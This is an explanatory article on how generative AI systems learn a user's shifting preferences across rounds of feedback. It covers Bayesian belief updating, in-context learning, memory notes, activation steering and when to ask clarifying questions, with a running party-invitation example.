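# How Generative AI Systems Adapt to a User's Preferences over Several Rounds of Feedback

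## What does it mean for a generative model to adapt to a user over several rounds?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request. People rarely get what they want from its first output, so they comment on it, ask for changes, choose between versions or give up. A system adapts when it uses those reactions to make its next output fit that person better. Researchers study how a system can work out what a particular user wants now, which may differ from what most people want and from what the same user wanted a few minutes ago.

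Suppose a woman organising a street party asks a chatbot to write an invitation to her neighbours. The first draft is four cheerful paragraphs with two puns. She replies that it is too long and too jolly. The second draft is plain and sixty words long. She likes it better, and adds that children are welcome. The third draft mentions the children, but now she thinks it sounds like a notice from the council and asks for the jokes back. She does not say whether she wants the extra length back too.

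A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next in a text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its input. The weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation, so only the input changes. By default, a chat model receives the whole conversation again each time it responds, including its own drafts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) questions this practice. The context window is the text a model can read at once. One output and the user's reply to it make a turn, or round, and one continuous conversation is a session.

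Conversations often last several turns. In the data behind *MonitrLLM* (2026), a community project for evaluating language models, 61.5% of conversations went beyond the first exchange, and those about writing and editing averaged 5.88 turns. Participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up, compared with 12.0% of single exchanges. Hard tasks probably account for some of that gap, since they need more turns whatever the model does. Even so, a long conversation is poor evidence that the model is adapting well, because users often continue when they haven't yet got what they wanted.

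### The forms that feedback takes

The party organiser gave all her feedback as written critiques. She could also have picked one of two drafts, scored a draft out of ten, cut the puns herself, reworded her first request, or copied the text and left without comment. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) groups these signals into evaluative feedback (rankings and ratings), corrective feedback (direct edits), guidance (instructions, critiques, demonstrations) and implicit feedback, which the system infers from what the user does.

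Forms of feedback differ a good deal in how much they convey. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information. A low score shows that something is wrong but not what. An edit shows exactly what the user wanted changed but not why. A user who deletes a pun may dislike all puns or only that one. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because it can come from a satisfied user or from one who has given up.

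In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages after the opening request in 109 real conversations. They looked for praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and supplying the fix, and asking for something missing. More than half of the messages at later turns contained feedback, but praise was rare. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the labels, with a Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.70 on whether a message contained any feedback and 0.60 on which kind. Later messages are also not always reactions to the last output. Huang and colleagues, using a language model as classifier, found that 36.4% of user turns in multi-turn conversations made sense on their own.

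A user's complaint may apply to everyone who asks the same question or only to that user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model judge which complaints from real conversations applied to everyone. It judged that 47.9% did, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. Some of the rest were personal. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That reply should change the next recipe this user gets, but not the recipes other users get.

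Users also seem to leave more unsaid than they used to. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations of 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was from stating the requested action to relying on the system to infer it. People who share their chats may not be typical, but if the trend is general, the model now has to find out more of what the user wants.

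### Why training leaves the individual to be found

A chat model meets its user with preference training already behind it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the standard recipe. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Labelers then rank several outputs for the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to assign each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a number $r(x,y)$ that is higher for the answers people preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to choices:

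$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. It is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, 0.73 if the reward for $y$ is one point higher, and 0.88 if it is two points higher.

The formula uses the same $r$ for every user. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contract labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that where labelers disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target.

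Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 55 of 100 raters like a short answer best, then a medium one, then a long one, while the other 45 prefer medium, then long, then short. The short answer is preferred to each rival by 55 raters, so it scores 0.55. The medium answer is preferred to the short one by 45 raters and to the long one by all 100, so it scores 0.725 and ranks first, even though a majority prefers the short answer. Real training departs from these ideal conditions, but a bias in this direction is plausible. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic complaint that Borda's rule can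 favour bland options over distinctive ones.

In theory, one remedy is to give each type of person $i$ a separate reward function $r_i$ in the same formula, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does. But learning $r_i$ for a new user is difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that even the best general model in its tests, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain when picking the answer that suited a particular user.

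*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a shared reward model's scores to each of 1,394 raters and cut the error in predicting their ratings by 8.58%. The adjustment only stretches and shifts each person's scale, and it did not change how accurately the model picks the preferred answer of a pair. The result therefore shows that people use a 0–100 scale differently, but not that they want different things.

Without better information, a model fills the gaps in a request with what it has learned about people in general. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, give the example of a request for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree, which leaves open the kind of tree and the colour of the robot. Such guesses save users the time of spelling everything out. But they lean towards majority tastes, so a user with unusual tastes has more to correct during the conversation.

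### A preference state that the system never sees

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for whether models notice changed preferences, formalises the problem. The user has a hidden preference state $u_t$, a list with one value for each thing she cares about. For the party organiser after her first reply, it might be (length: short; tone: plain). The system has a history $H_t$ of what both sides have written so far. The reward $R(x, r; u_t)$ measures how well response $r$ in situation $x$ suits her current preferences. The system observes only $H_t$, not $u_t$, $R$ or which entries of $u_t$ have just changed. In *HorizonBench*, $t$ counts conversations, but it can equally well count turns.

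The best a system can do is to hold a belief, $b_t(u) = P(u_t = u \mid H_t)$, which gives each possible state a probability, and to choose the response with the highest expected reward:

$$r_t = \arg\max_{r} \sum_u b_t(u)\, R(x, r; u)$$

The policy is the rule that maps the history $H_t$ to a response. A model can have every word of $H_t$ available and still rank its drafts by a preference that the user has dropped, so access to what she wrote is not enough for the model to adapt to her.

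*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses the example of a restaurant search to distinguish three ways a user's wishes can shift. The paper finds that such shifts usually lower a model's accuracy.

- **Revealing more.** The user asks for a good restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan. The wish itself is the same as before; $u_t$ stands still while $H_t$ grows. The system should add the new detail and keep everything else.
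- **Revising a detail.** New York becomes Brooklyn. Now $u_t$ itself has changed, and the system should replace one value without disturbing the rest.
- **Switching task.** The user stops searching and wants to book a table. The goal is new, but the place and the diet carry over.

The party organiser revealed a wish when she mentioned the children and revised one when she asked for the jokes again. If she had then asked for a two-line text message reminding people of the date, she would have switched tasks. The details about the date and the children would still have applied, but the layout of the invitation would not. One message can do several of these things at once. It can also be unclear how far a revision applies, as with the length of her invitation.

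Treating a preference as a hidden state assumes that it already exists. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that often it does not. They describe a user who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" and cannot answer when the assistant asks which. The user finds an intimate draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and realises only after several more turns that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained. Kim and colleagues therefore model wishes as a tree that runs from vague to specific, with branches that the user discovers as the drafts touch on them. For simplicity, they assume that the user keeps a wish once they discover it. The party organiser does not fit that assumption, because she rejected jokes, saw an invitation without them, and found that she wanted them after all. Whether to call this a change of mind or a discovery is partly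 a matter of taste, and the system has to do much the same thing in either case.

### A worked example

How far should one reaction move the system's belief? Suppose that a user is either "concise" or "detailed", that the system starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and that in every round it offers a short and a long answer. A concise user picks the short one with probability 0.8, a detailed user with probability 0.3. The user picks the short answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

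$$P(\text{concise} \mid \text{short}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

A second short choice raises the belief that the user is concise to 0.88. Then the user picks the long answer, and the belief falls to 0.67, because a concise user makes that choice with probability 0.2 and a detailed one with probability 0.7. The user is still more likely to be concise, so the long choice was probably an exception.

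This calculation assumes that the user's preference never changes. If it instead flips with probability 0.1 between rounds, the system has to account for a possible flip before weighing each new choice. After the first round, its belief therefore drops from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 0.68 before it considers the second choice.

| Round | User's choice | Belief in "concise", fixed preference | Belief in "concise", flips possible |
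|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | short | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 3 | long | 0.67 | 0.50 |

After the same three choices, the second system favors neither preference. The difference between the systems grows with the length of the history. After ten short choices, the system that assumes a fixed preference is almost certain that the user prefers short answers, and a user who then changed would have to pick the long answer eight times before that belief fell below one half. In the system that allows for flips, the belief never rises above about 0.94, and two long choices are enough to bring it below one half. But this system also overreacts when the user has not changed. A user who prefers concise answers still picks the long answer one time in five, and one such choice lowers the belief from 0.94 to 0.62, while the other system's belief hardly moves.

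So stability and responsiveness conflict, and the right balance depends on how often people change their preferences, which calculation alone can't determine. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after events in their lives. They found that 17.5% of the events brought a marked change in several preferences. This is a rate per life event, based on ratings about two weeks apart, so it can't be used to estimate how often someone changes her mind between two drafts of an invitation.

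In the example, the user can only choose between two answers, which is weak evidence. Written feedback eases the conflict because it can be stronger evidence. Someone who still wanted no jokes would be very unlikely to write "put the jokes back", so even a cautious system should shift most of its belief at once. Chat models do not explicitly do this calculation, but it helps in judging how much a given reaction should count.

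Systems learned from users' reactions long before language models existed. In relevance feedback, a search technique that Gerard Salton's SMART system popularised around 1970, the user marks some results as relevant and others as not. The Rocchio (1971) algorithm then moves the query towards the relevant results, with separate weights for the original query and the feedback. Recommender systems usually learn from clicks and purchases, and conversational recommenders later added questions and critiques in words. They still chose from an existing catalogue, whereas a generative model can make something new to fit the user's preferences.

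### Where the learning is kept

A system has to store what it learns about a user somewhere, and *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists three places: the context window, an external store and the weights. The simplest is the context window, which holds the text of the conversation. That text includes both the organiser's "too jolly" remark and her later request for jokes. Nothing marks the earlier remark as out of date, so the model has to infer from their order which one still applies. A new session starts without any of this text unless the system also saves it elsewhere.

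Written notes carry a preference across sessions. ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws notes from past chats. But notes become outdated. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a user who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore and still gets suggestions for Singapore after returning home. A newer version of the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over.

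A preference lasts longest in the model's weights, but it is also hardest to correct there. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, points out that people can inspect, revise and delete an external text record, while information in the weights is difficult to locate and may take renewed editing or retraining to remove. If the party organiser's dislike of jokes were stored in a note rather than in the weights, she could delete it herself.

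## How can a model change its answers during a conversation when its weights stay fixed?

The chatbot's second draft for the party organiser differs from its first mainly because the transcript now includes her complaint that the invitation was too long and too jolly. The model uses this longer text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The chatbot's software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the new draft is complete. After her complaint, "Hooray" is an unlikely opening, though it may have been a likely one before.

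Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns from the text in its context window and not through a change in its weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat it as a form of Bayesian inference. In their account, training gives the model a stock of concepts, and the conversation $x$ shifts how strongly each one shapes the output. For two rival concepts, say a plain tone and a jolly one, the odds follow

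$$\log\frac{p(\text{plain}\mid x)}{p(\text{jolly}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{plain})}{p(\text{jolly})} + \log\frac{p(x\mid\text{plain})}{p(x\mid\text{jolly})}$$

The first term on the right is the model's leaning from training, and the second is the evidence in the conversation. Suppose training makes a jolly invitation four times as likely as a plain one. A blunt complaint that favours the plain tone by 20 to 1 makes the odds 5 to 1 in its favour. A mild hint that favours the plain tone by only 2 to 1 leaves the jolly tone ahead by 2 to 1. So a hint can shift the model's probabilities without changing the next draft much.

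Bigelow and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they added more examples of a behaviour to the context. The model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Their formula closely predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data, with a correlation of 0.98. But the formula only relates inputs to outputs, and a model could produce the same curve by other means.

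### How close does this come to proper belief updating?

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with an ideal reasoner on a task small enough for exact calculation. In each of five rounds, the model receives three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one to a simulated user. The user then reveals which flight they prefer, but not why. Each user has a fixed weight for every feature (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one who is indifferent to every feature.

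The ideal reasoner, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 candidates as equally likely. After each choice, it discards every candidate who would have picked a different flight and bases its next recommendation on the average preference weights of those who remain. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing is right a third of the time.

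| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights) | 45% | 58% |
| People playing the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |

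Most of the off-the-shelf models improved little after the first choice. Neither prompting them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped meaningfully. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

The last two rows matter more because they show that a small model can learn to adapt. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on recorded conversations before the models talked with any new users. In one set of recordings, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations and was often wrong in the early rounds. All three models did better when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. A likely reason is that the transcript of a first round contains no evidence of which flight is right, so a model trained on right answers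 learns to make recommendations that the evidence can't support. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations always follow from what the user has shown so far.

The skill also carried over to other tasks. Gemma had no training on hotels, but its final accuracy at recommending them rose from 37% to 66%. On a shopping task with real products, it rose from 54% to 73%.

Results with 500 people who chose flights for themselves were less clear-cut. The off-the-shelf models did well from the start but did not improve. Qiu and colleagues think these models were relying on tastes that most people share. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant improved from round to round, but they clearly beat the off-the-shelf models only in some model families. They also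 beat the Bayesian Assistant itself. People sometimes choose against their stated preferences, and a single inconsistent choice makes the Assistant permanently rule out the correct description of the user.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained Gemma models represent something like a belief about the user, since a model could imitate the Assistant's recommendations without one. They trained simple classifiers to predict the Assistant's belief from a model's internal activity, and this worked from the middle layers onwards. They then overwrote part of that activity with a pattern typical of a particular kind of user, such as one who wants low prices. In the model trained to imitate the Assistant, the recommendations mostly changed when the new belief implied a change and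 stayed the same when it did not, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance, so it seems to hold some information about the user that it hardly uses.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also blocked some of the paths that carry information between parts of the transcript. When the model could only pass a running estimate from one round to the next, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only combine the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. So the model seems to infer the user's preferences more from the whole transcript than from a running estimate, although neither route alone explains its performance.

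Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to the model's accuracy. That is appropriate for the flight task, because the users' preferences never change. It would be a fault with the party organiser, because "no jokes" followed by "put the jokes back" calls for a different invitation than the same messages in reverse order. Language models can take account of order, but training on users whose preferences never change doesn't teach them to favour later choices over earlier ones.

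Models also often update their estimates by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a series of coin flips and asked for the probability that the next would be heads. After eight heads in ten flips, the ideal estimate is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 1. In a second task, the models saw a user's film ratings and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but that did not reliably improve their predictions of the user's rating for another film.

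Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can report about a user and how it uses that information. They asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then had a separate program calculate the recommendation from those ratings. The off-the-shelf models did better this way than when they recommended a flight directly, and the two methods agreed less than half the time. Having the model write down its estimate of the user's preferences before acting on it may therefore help.

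### Keeping a written estimate of the user

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an early system of this kind for writing assistants. Their framework, PRELUDE, treats the user's edits to each draft as evidence of a hidden preference. Their method, CIPHER, turns those edits into short descriptions in plain language:

1. The user supplies something to work on, such as an article to summarise. CIPHER finds the most similar past items, up to five of them, and retrieves the description that it stored with each.
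2. A language model merges these descriptions into one, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are substantial, the language model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the changes. If they are minor, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. Either way, it stores the result for later tasks.

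The measure of success is the total editing that the user has to do:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the draft in round $t$, $y'_t$ is the user's version, and $\Delta$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Edit distance measures the user's effort only roughly. Cutting a five-token pun gives a distance of 5 and moving it to the end of the invitation can give 10, though either takes a few seconds. Replacing the one wrong word in a long letter gives a distance of 1, even though finding it can take much longer.

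GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds, with a different preference for each kind of source. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages as bullet points and news articles as stories for young children. CIPHER reduced the editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. The choice of which description to retrieve mattered a great deal. When the assistant inferred one description from the early rounds and applied it to every summary, the user had to edit more than with no learning (about 65,000 tokens against 48,000).

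In CIPHER's best result for summaries, the simulated user edited about 33,000 tokens, five times as many as when the assistant knew the true preference. Real users would probably be harder to learn from, because the simulated user checked every draft against a fixed list of preferences and edited whatever fell short.

An edit can have several explanations, so a written estimate of the user's preferences can be wrong from the start. In *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, Wu (2026) describes a system that uses its description of a person to predict what they will do next, and revises the description when the prediction fails. A cap on the size of each revision sets the balance between stability and responsiveness, and keeps one odd message from overturning the whole description. The method correctly predicted real decisions by 100 Reddit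 authors 61.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a model that had no information about the author and 56.0% for one that only retrieved memories. With 100 authors, a three-point lead could easily be chance.

Users can also check the preferences themselves. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that ranks a stored preference lower in situations where the user often rejects it, and adopts the user's new wording if they keep rewording it. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) presents a tool for making video clips. It shows users the preferences it has retrieved and lets them confirm or dismiss each one before it affects the clip. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes a statistical model of a user's choices and translates its inferences into everyday categories, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The user can move an inference to another category, and the correction feeds back into the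 model.

ChatGPT's memory keeps written estimates of preferences for hundreds of millions of users. Until June 2026, the background process that draws notes from past chats only supplemented the list of saved memories. The version OpenAI released that month made this process the basis of the whole memory system. Users can view a summary page with the highlights of what ChatGPT has stored about them, correct or add to it, and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. OpenAI reports gains on tests of whether the memory carries facts into new chats, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Changes tied to a known date, such as the end of a trip to Singapore, are easier to handle than changes in taste. No date marks when a user stops liking jokes, and Li and colleagues found that models often keep following such superseded preferences.

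### Steering the model's internal activity

Feedback can also change a model's answers without adding any text to the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these hidden states while the model writes, without changing the weights.

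Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compute such a vector from a user's past conversations. For each session $s$, they average the hidden states over the model's first reply, $h_{s,0}$, and over its reply after the user's feedback, $h_{s,1}$. The difference between the two is the change that the feedback produced. They then average these differences over the user's $S$ sessions and add the result, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the hidden state $z$ whenever the model answers a new request:

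$$d_s = h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}, \qquad v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s, \qquad \tilde{z} = z + \alpha v_u$$

A single difference $d_s$ is poor evidence of a user's taste, because it contains everything that changed between the two replies. When the party organiser adds that children are welcome, the next draft differs from the last mainly because it mentions children. A vector from that one exchange might push her later emails towards mentioning children. Two replies may also differ because the user corrected a fact, moved on to the next part of the task or changed the topic.

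Averaging is meant to solve this. If each difference is the user's lasting taste plus an unrelated remainder, the remainders partly cancel out, so their average over 60 sessions is smaller by a factor of about √60, or nearly 8. But averaging can't remove a change that recurs for reasons other than the user's taste. If replies generally become more specific as a conversation goes on, that trend ends up in every user's vector.

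Wang and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the open model Qwen3. They had a language model play 40 users, based on public LinkedIn profiles, in 60 four-round conversations each. Another model, which knew the profile, then compared answers on ten new topics per user. The comparisons produced Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Steering worked best when it used the last reply of each session instead of the first revised one, raising the smaller model's rating from 1364 to 1605. By the Elo formula, that gap means the steered answer wins about four comparisons in five. The larger model gained about as much.

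On PrefEval, a benchmark that follows a stated preference with unrelated conversation, steering raised the smaller model's accuracy at identifying the preference from 78.4% to 83.6%, and at writing answers that respected it from 68.8% to 76.4%. Stronger steering brought no further improvement.

It is less certain how much of the gain is personal. As a control, the researchers steered answers for five of the users with other people's vectors. Each user's own vector did better, but only by 32 to 72 rating points on the smaller model, compared with a best gain of about 240 over no steering. Ratings from different sets of comparisons may not be strictly comparable, and five users is a small sample. Even so, the small gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from changes that most of these simulated users asked for. A reversed vector did far worse than the original, which confirms that the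 direction matters but not that the direction is specific to one person.

In Bigelow and colleagues' terms, a steering vector changes the model's initial leaning, while the conversation supplies evidence. The vector pushes the model the same way whatever the request, so it suits a lasting preference, such as wanting the steps of a calculation shown. It does not suit a user who wants jokes in party invitations but not in letters to the council, because her feedback on the two would partly cancel out when averaged.

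### What each approach loses, shows and costs

| Where the adaptation comes from | What goes missing as the history grows | What the user can inspect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript | Nothing until the context window is full, but outdated remarks stay in | Every message, but not what the model infers from them | More text to process at every turn |
| A written estimate | Details and exceptions that the summary omits | The description, where the product shows it | Extra model calls to write and update it |
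| A steering vector | Everything except the average change | A list of numbers with no readable meaning | Access to the model's internals, and probably a new vector after each model update |

The total number of tokens a model processes grows faster than the conversation. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a 20-turn conversation is 10,000 tokens long, but the model processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens in total, unless the provider saves and reuses earlier computation. Written estimates of the user's preferences can avoid much of this processing. In Gao and colleagues' experiment on summaries, putting past edits into the prompt in full used about 800,000 tokens over 200 rounds, while CIPHER used 300,000 and left the user less to edit. For emails, the full edits took roughly 1.2 million tokens and barely improved on an assistant that learned nothing.

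Keeping notes on every user of a product takes a lot of computing. OpenAI had to cut the computing needed for its background process to about a fifth before it could offer the new memory to free users. A steering vector adds no text to the prompt, but someone has to collect the conversations first. Companies that offer their models only through a text interface also don't give outsiders the access that the method needs.

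The transcript is the best of these records for the party organiser's three drafts because it contains her exact words in order, including her request to bring back the jokes. A note becomes more useful when she returns next summer, but even a correct note does not guarantee a suitable invitation. In the flight task, the models often recommended a flight that did not fit their own stated estimate of the user, so she would still have to read the draft.

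## When should the system ask what the user wants, and when should it guess?

When the party organiser asked for the jokes back, she did not say whether the invitation could also be longer again. The chatbot can ask her, or guess a length and write the next draft. A question takes time to read and answer, and it may annoy her if the answer seems obvious. If the chatbot guesses wrong, she spends a round of feedback reading a draft she does not want, working out what is wrong with it and replying. The choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, and on how much trouble a question is compared with a wasted draft.

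Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, put numbers on this for a simpler task, in which a shopping assistant has to work out which item a customer means. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and each question costs 0.1. With $\bar{q}$ as the average number of questions, the average score is

$$\bar{r} = (2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1) - 0.1\,\bar{q}$$

When two jackets are equally likely to be the right one, an assistant that guesses scores 0 on average, while one that asks a single question that settles the matter scores 0.9. When one jacket is 96% likely to be right, guessing it scores 0.92 on average, so asking the same question would lower the score. Asking gives the higher score only when the best guess is less than 95% likely to be right. In the shopping data, two-thirds of the requests needed no question and about a quarter needed exactly one, so always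 asking and never asking both do badly.

Answers can mislead too, because people misread questions or reply carelessly. *CAPTURE* (2026), which covers how to tell real changes of preference from tampering with an agent's memory, accounts for this with a rule. The system should ask when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds the chance of a misleading answer plus the trouble of the question, measured as a fraction of the trouble of a wrong draft. If a question is a tenth as much trouble as a wrong draft and one answer in twenty misleads, the system should ask whenever its guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong.

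### How much one question can tell

Information gain measures how much a question is likely to reduce the system's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If $p_i$ is the probability that the user is of type $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \text{gain} = H(\text{type}) - \sum_a P(a)\, H(\text{type} \mid a)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. Two equally likely types give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0.

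Suppose 90% of users of one type would answer yes to a question, and only 10% of the other type would. Whatever the answer, the system ends up 90% sure of the user's type. That leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits of information. If the split is 60% to 40%, the system ends up only 60% sure, and the question yields 0.03 bits. The system would need to ask at least nineteen such questions to learn as much as it does from the first one. The choice between a short and a long answer in the earlier example yields 0.19 bits.

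Information gain doesn't measure how the answer will affect what the system does. Suppose the system is 80% sure that the organiser wants a short invitation. Under the shopping task's scoring, guessing has an expected score of 0.6. If the system asks the 60/40 question and the answer points towards a long invitation, it is still 73% sure of "short", so it writes the same draft and loses 0.1 for asking. The answer to the 90/10 question can change the system's guess, so asking it raises the chance of a right draft to 90% and the expected score to 0.7, after the deduction for asking.

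Decision theorists call this the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$, given a conversation $h$, as the expected quality of the best output after the answer $o$, minus that of the best output available now:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

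Here $U(y)$ is how well output $y$ serves the user. Their example is a picture of a family at breakfast. The kind of wood in the table usually hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if the picture is an advertisement for furniture.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask simulated users about details missing from their image requests. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. In a preregistered study with 76 people, it asked fewer questions and led to closer matches with a target picture. But when the researchers let the model decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details from simulated users.

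### What people leave out of their prompts

Users leave some preferences out of a prompt because they have not thought of them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for letting the model lead the conversation. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions the user and then predicts the user's decisions from the transcript. The model, GPT-4, made up examples for the user to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones.

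The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles someone would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is right to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants had five minutes with the model, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. The participants and the model then judged the same new cases separately, and the researchers compared their judgments.

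GATE beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons on a measure that rewards both accuracy and speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral topic. Participants generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. The questions also covered cases that few people would think to mention. One was whether it is acceptable to steal the bread if you can afford it but the shop is closed.

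People can also be wrong about their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". On that topic, the model predicted slightly less accurately with the written paragraphs than with no information, though this may be chance. A concrete case can bring out a preference that a general description misses, as the second draft did for the party organiser.

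### When asking makes the answer worse

Using what a user has said to improve a piece of writing is harder than using it to predict yes-or-no decisions, as GATE did. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on this harder task, using ten sets of problems that ranged from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. Each problem has a correct answer, but people want different explanations of it. An anxious patient may want plain words and reassurance, while someone studying for an exam wants the technical terms. Each simulated user cared about a few such attributes and answered only what the model asked.

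Every model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with a full list of the user's preferences. A language model then graded how well each answer suited the user. On the scale used here, 0 is the grade for the answer written with no information, and 100 is the grade for the answer written with the full list. A negative score means the user would have been better off if the model had not asked.

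This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29.0%. Each combination averages many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong may differ. The best combination scored only 40.3.

The models asked an average of about 1.5 of the five questions allowed. Conversations with more questions tended to end in answers that suited the user better (a correlation of 0.445), but that alone does not show that asking more would have helped. When the researchers made the models ask two, four or eight questions, the fit improved on social problems but not on mathematical and scientific ones. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect over-correction, in which a model changes parts of its answer that already suited the user.

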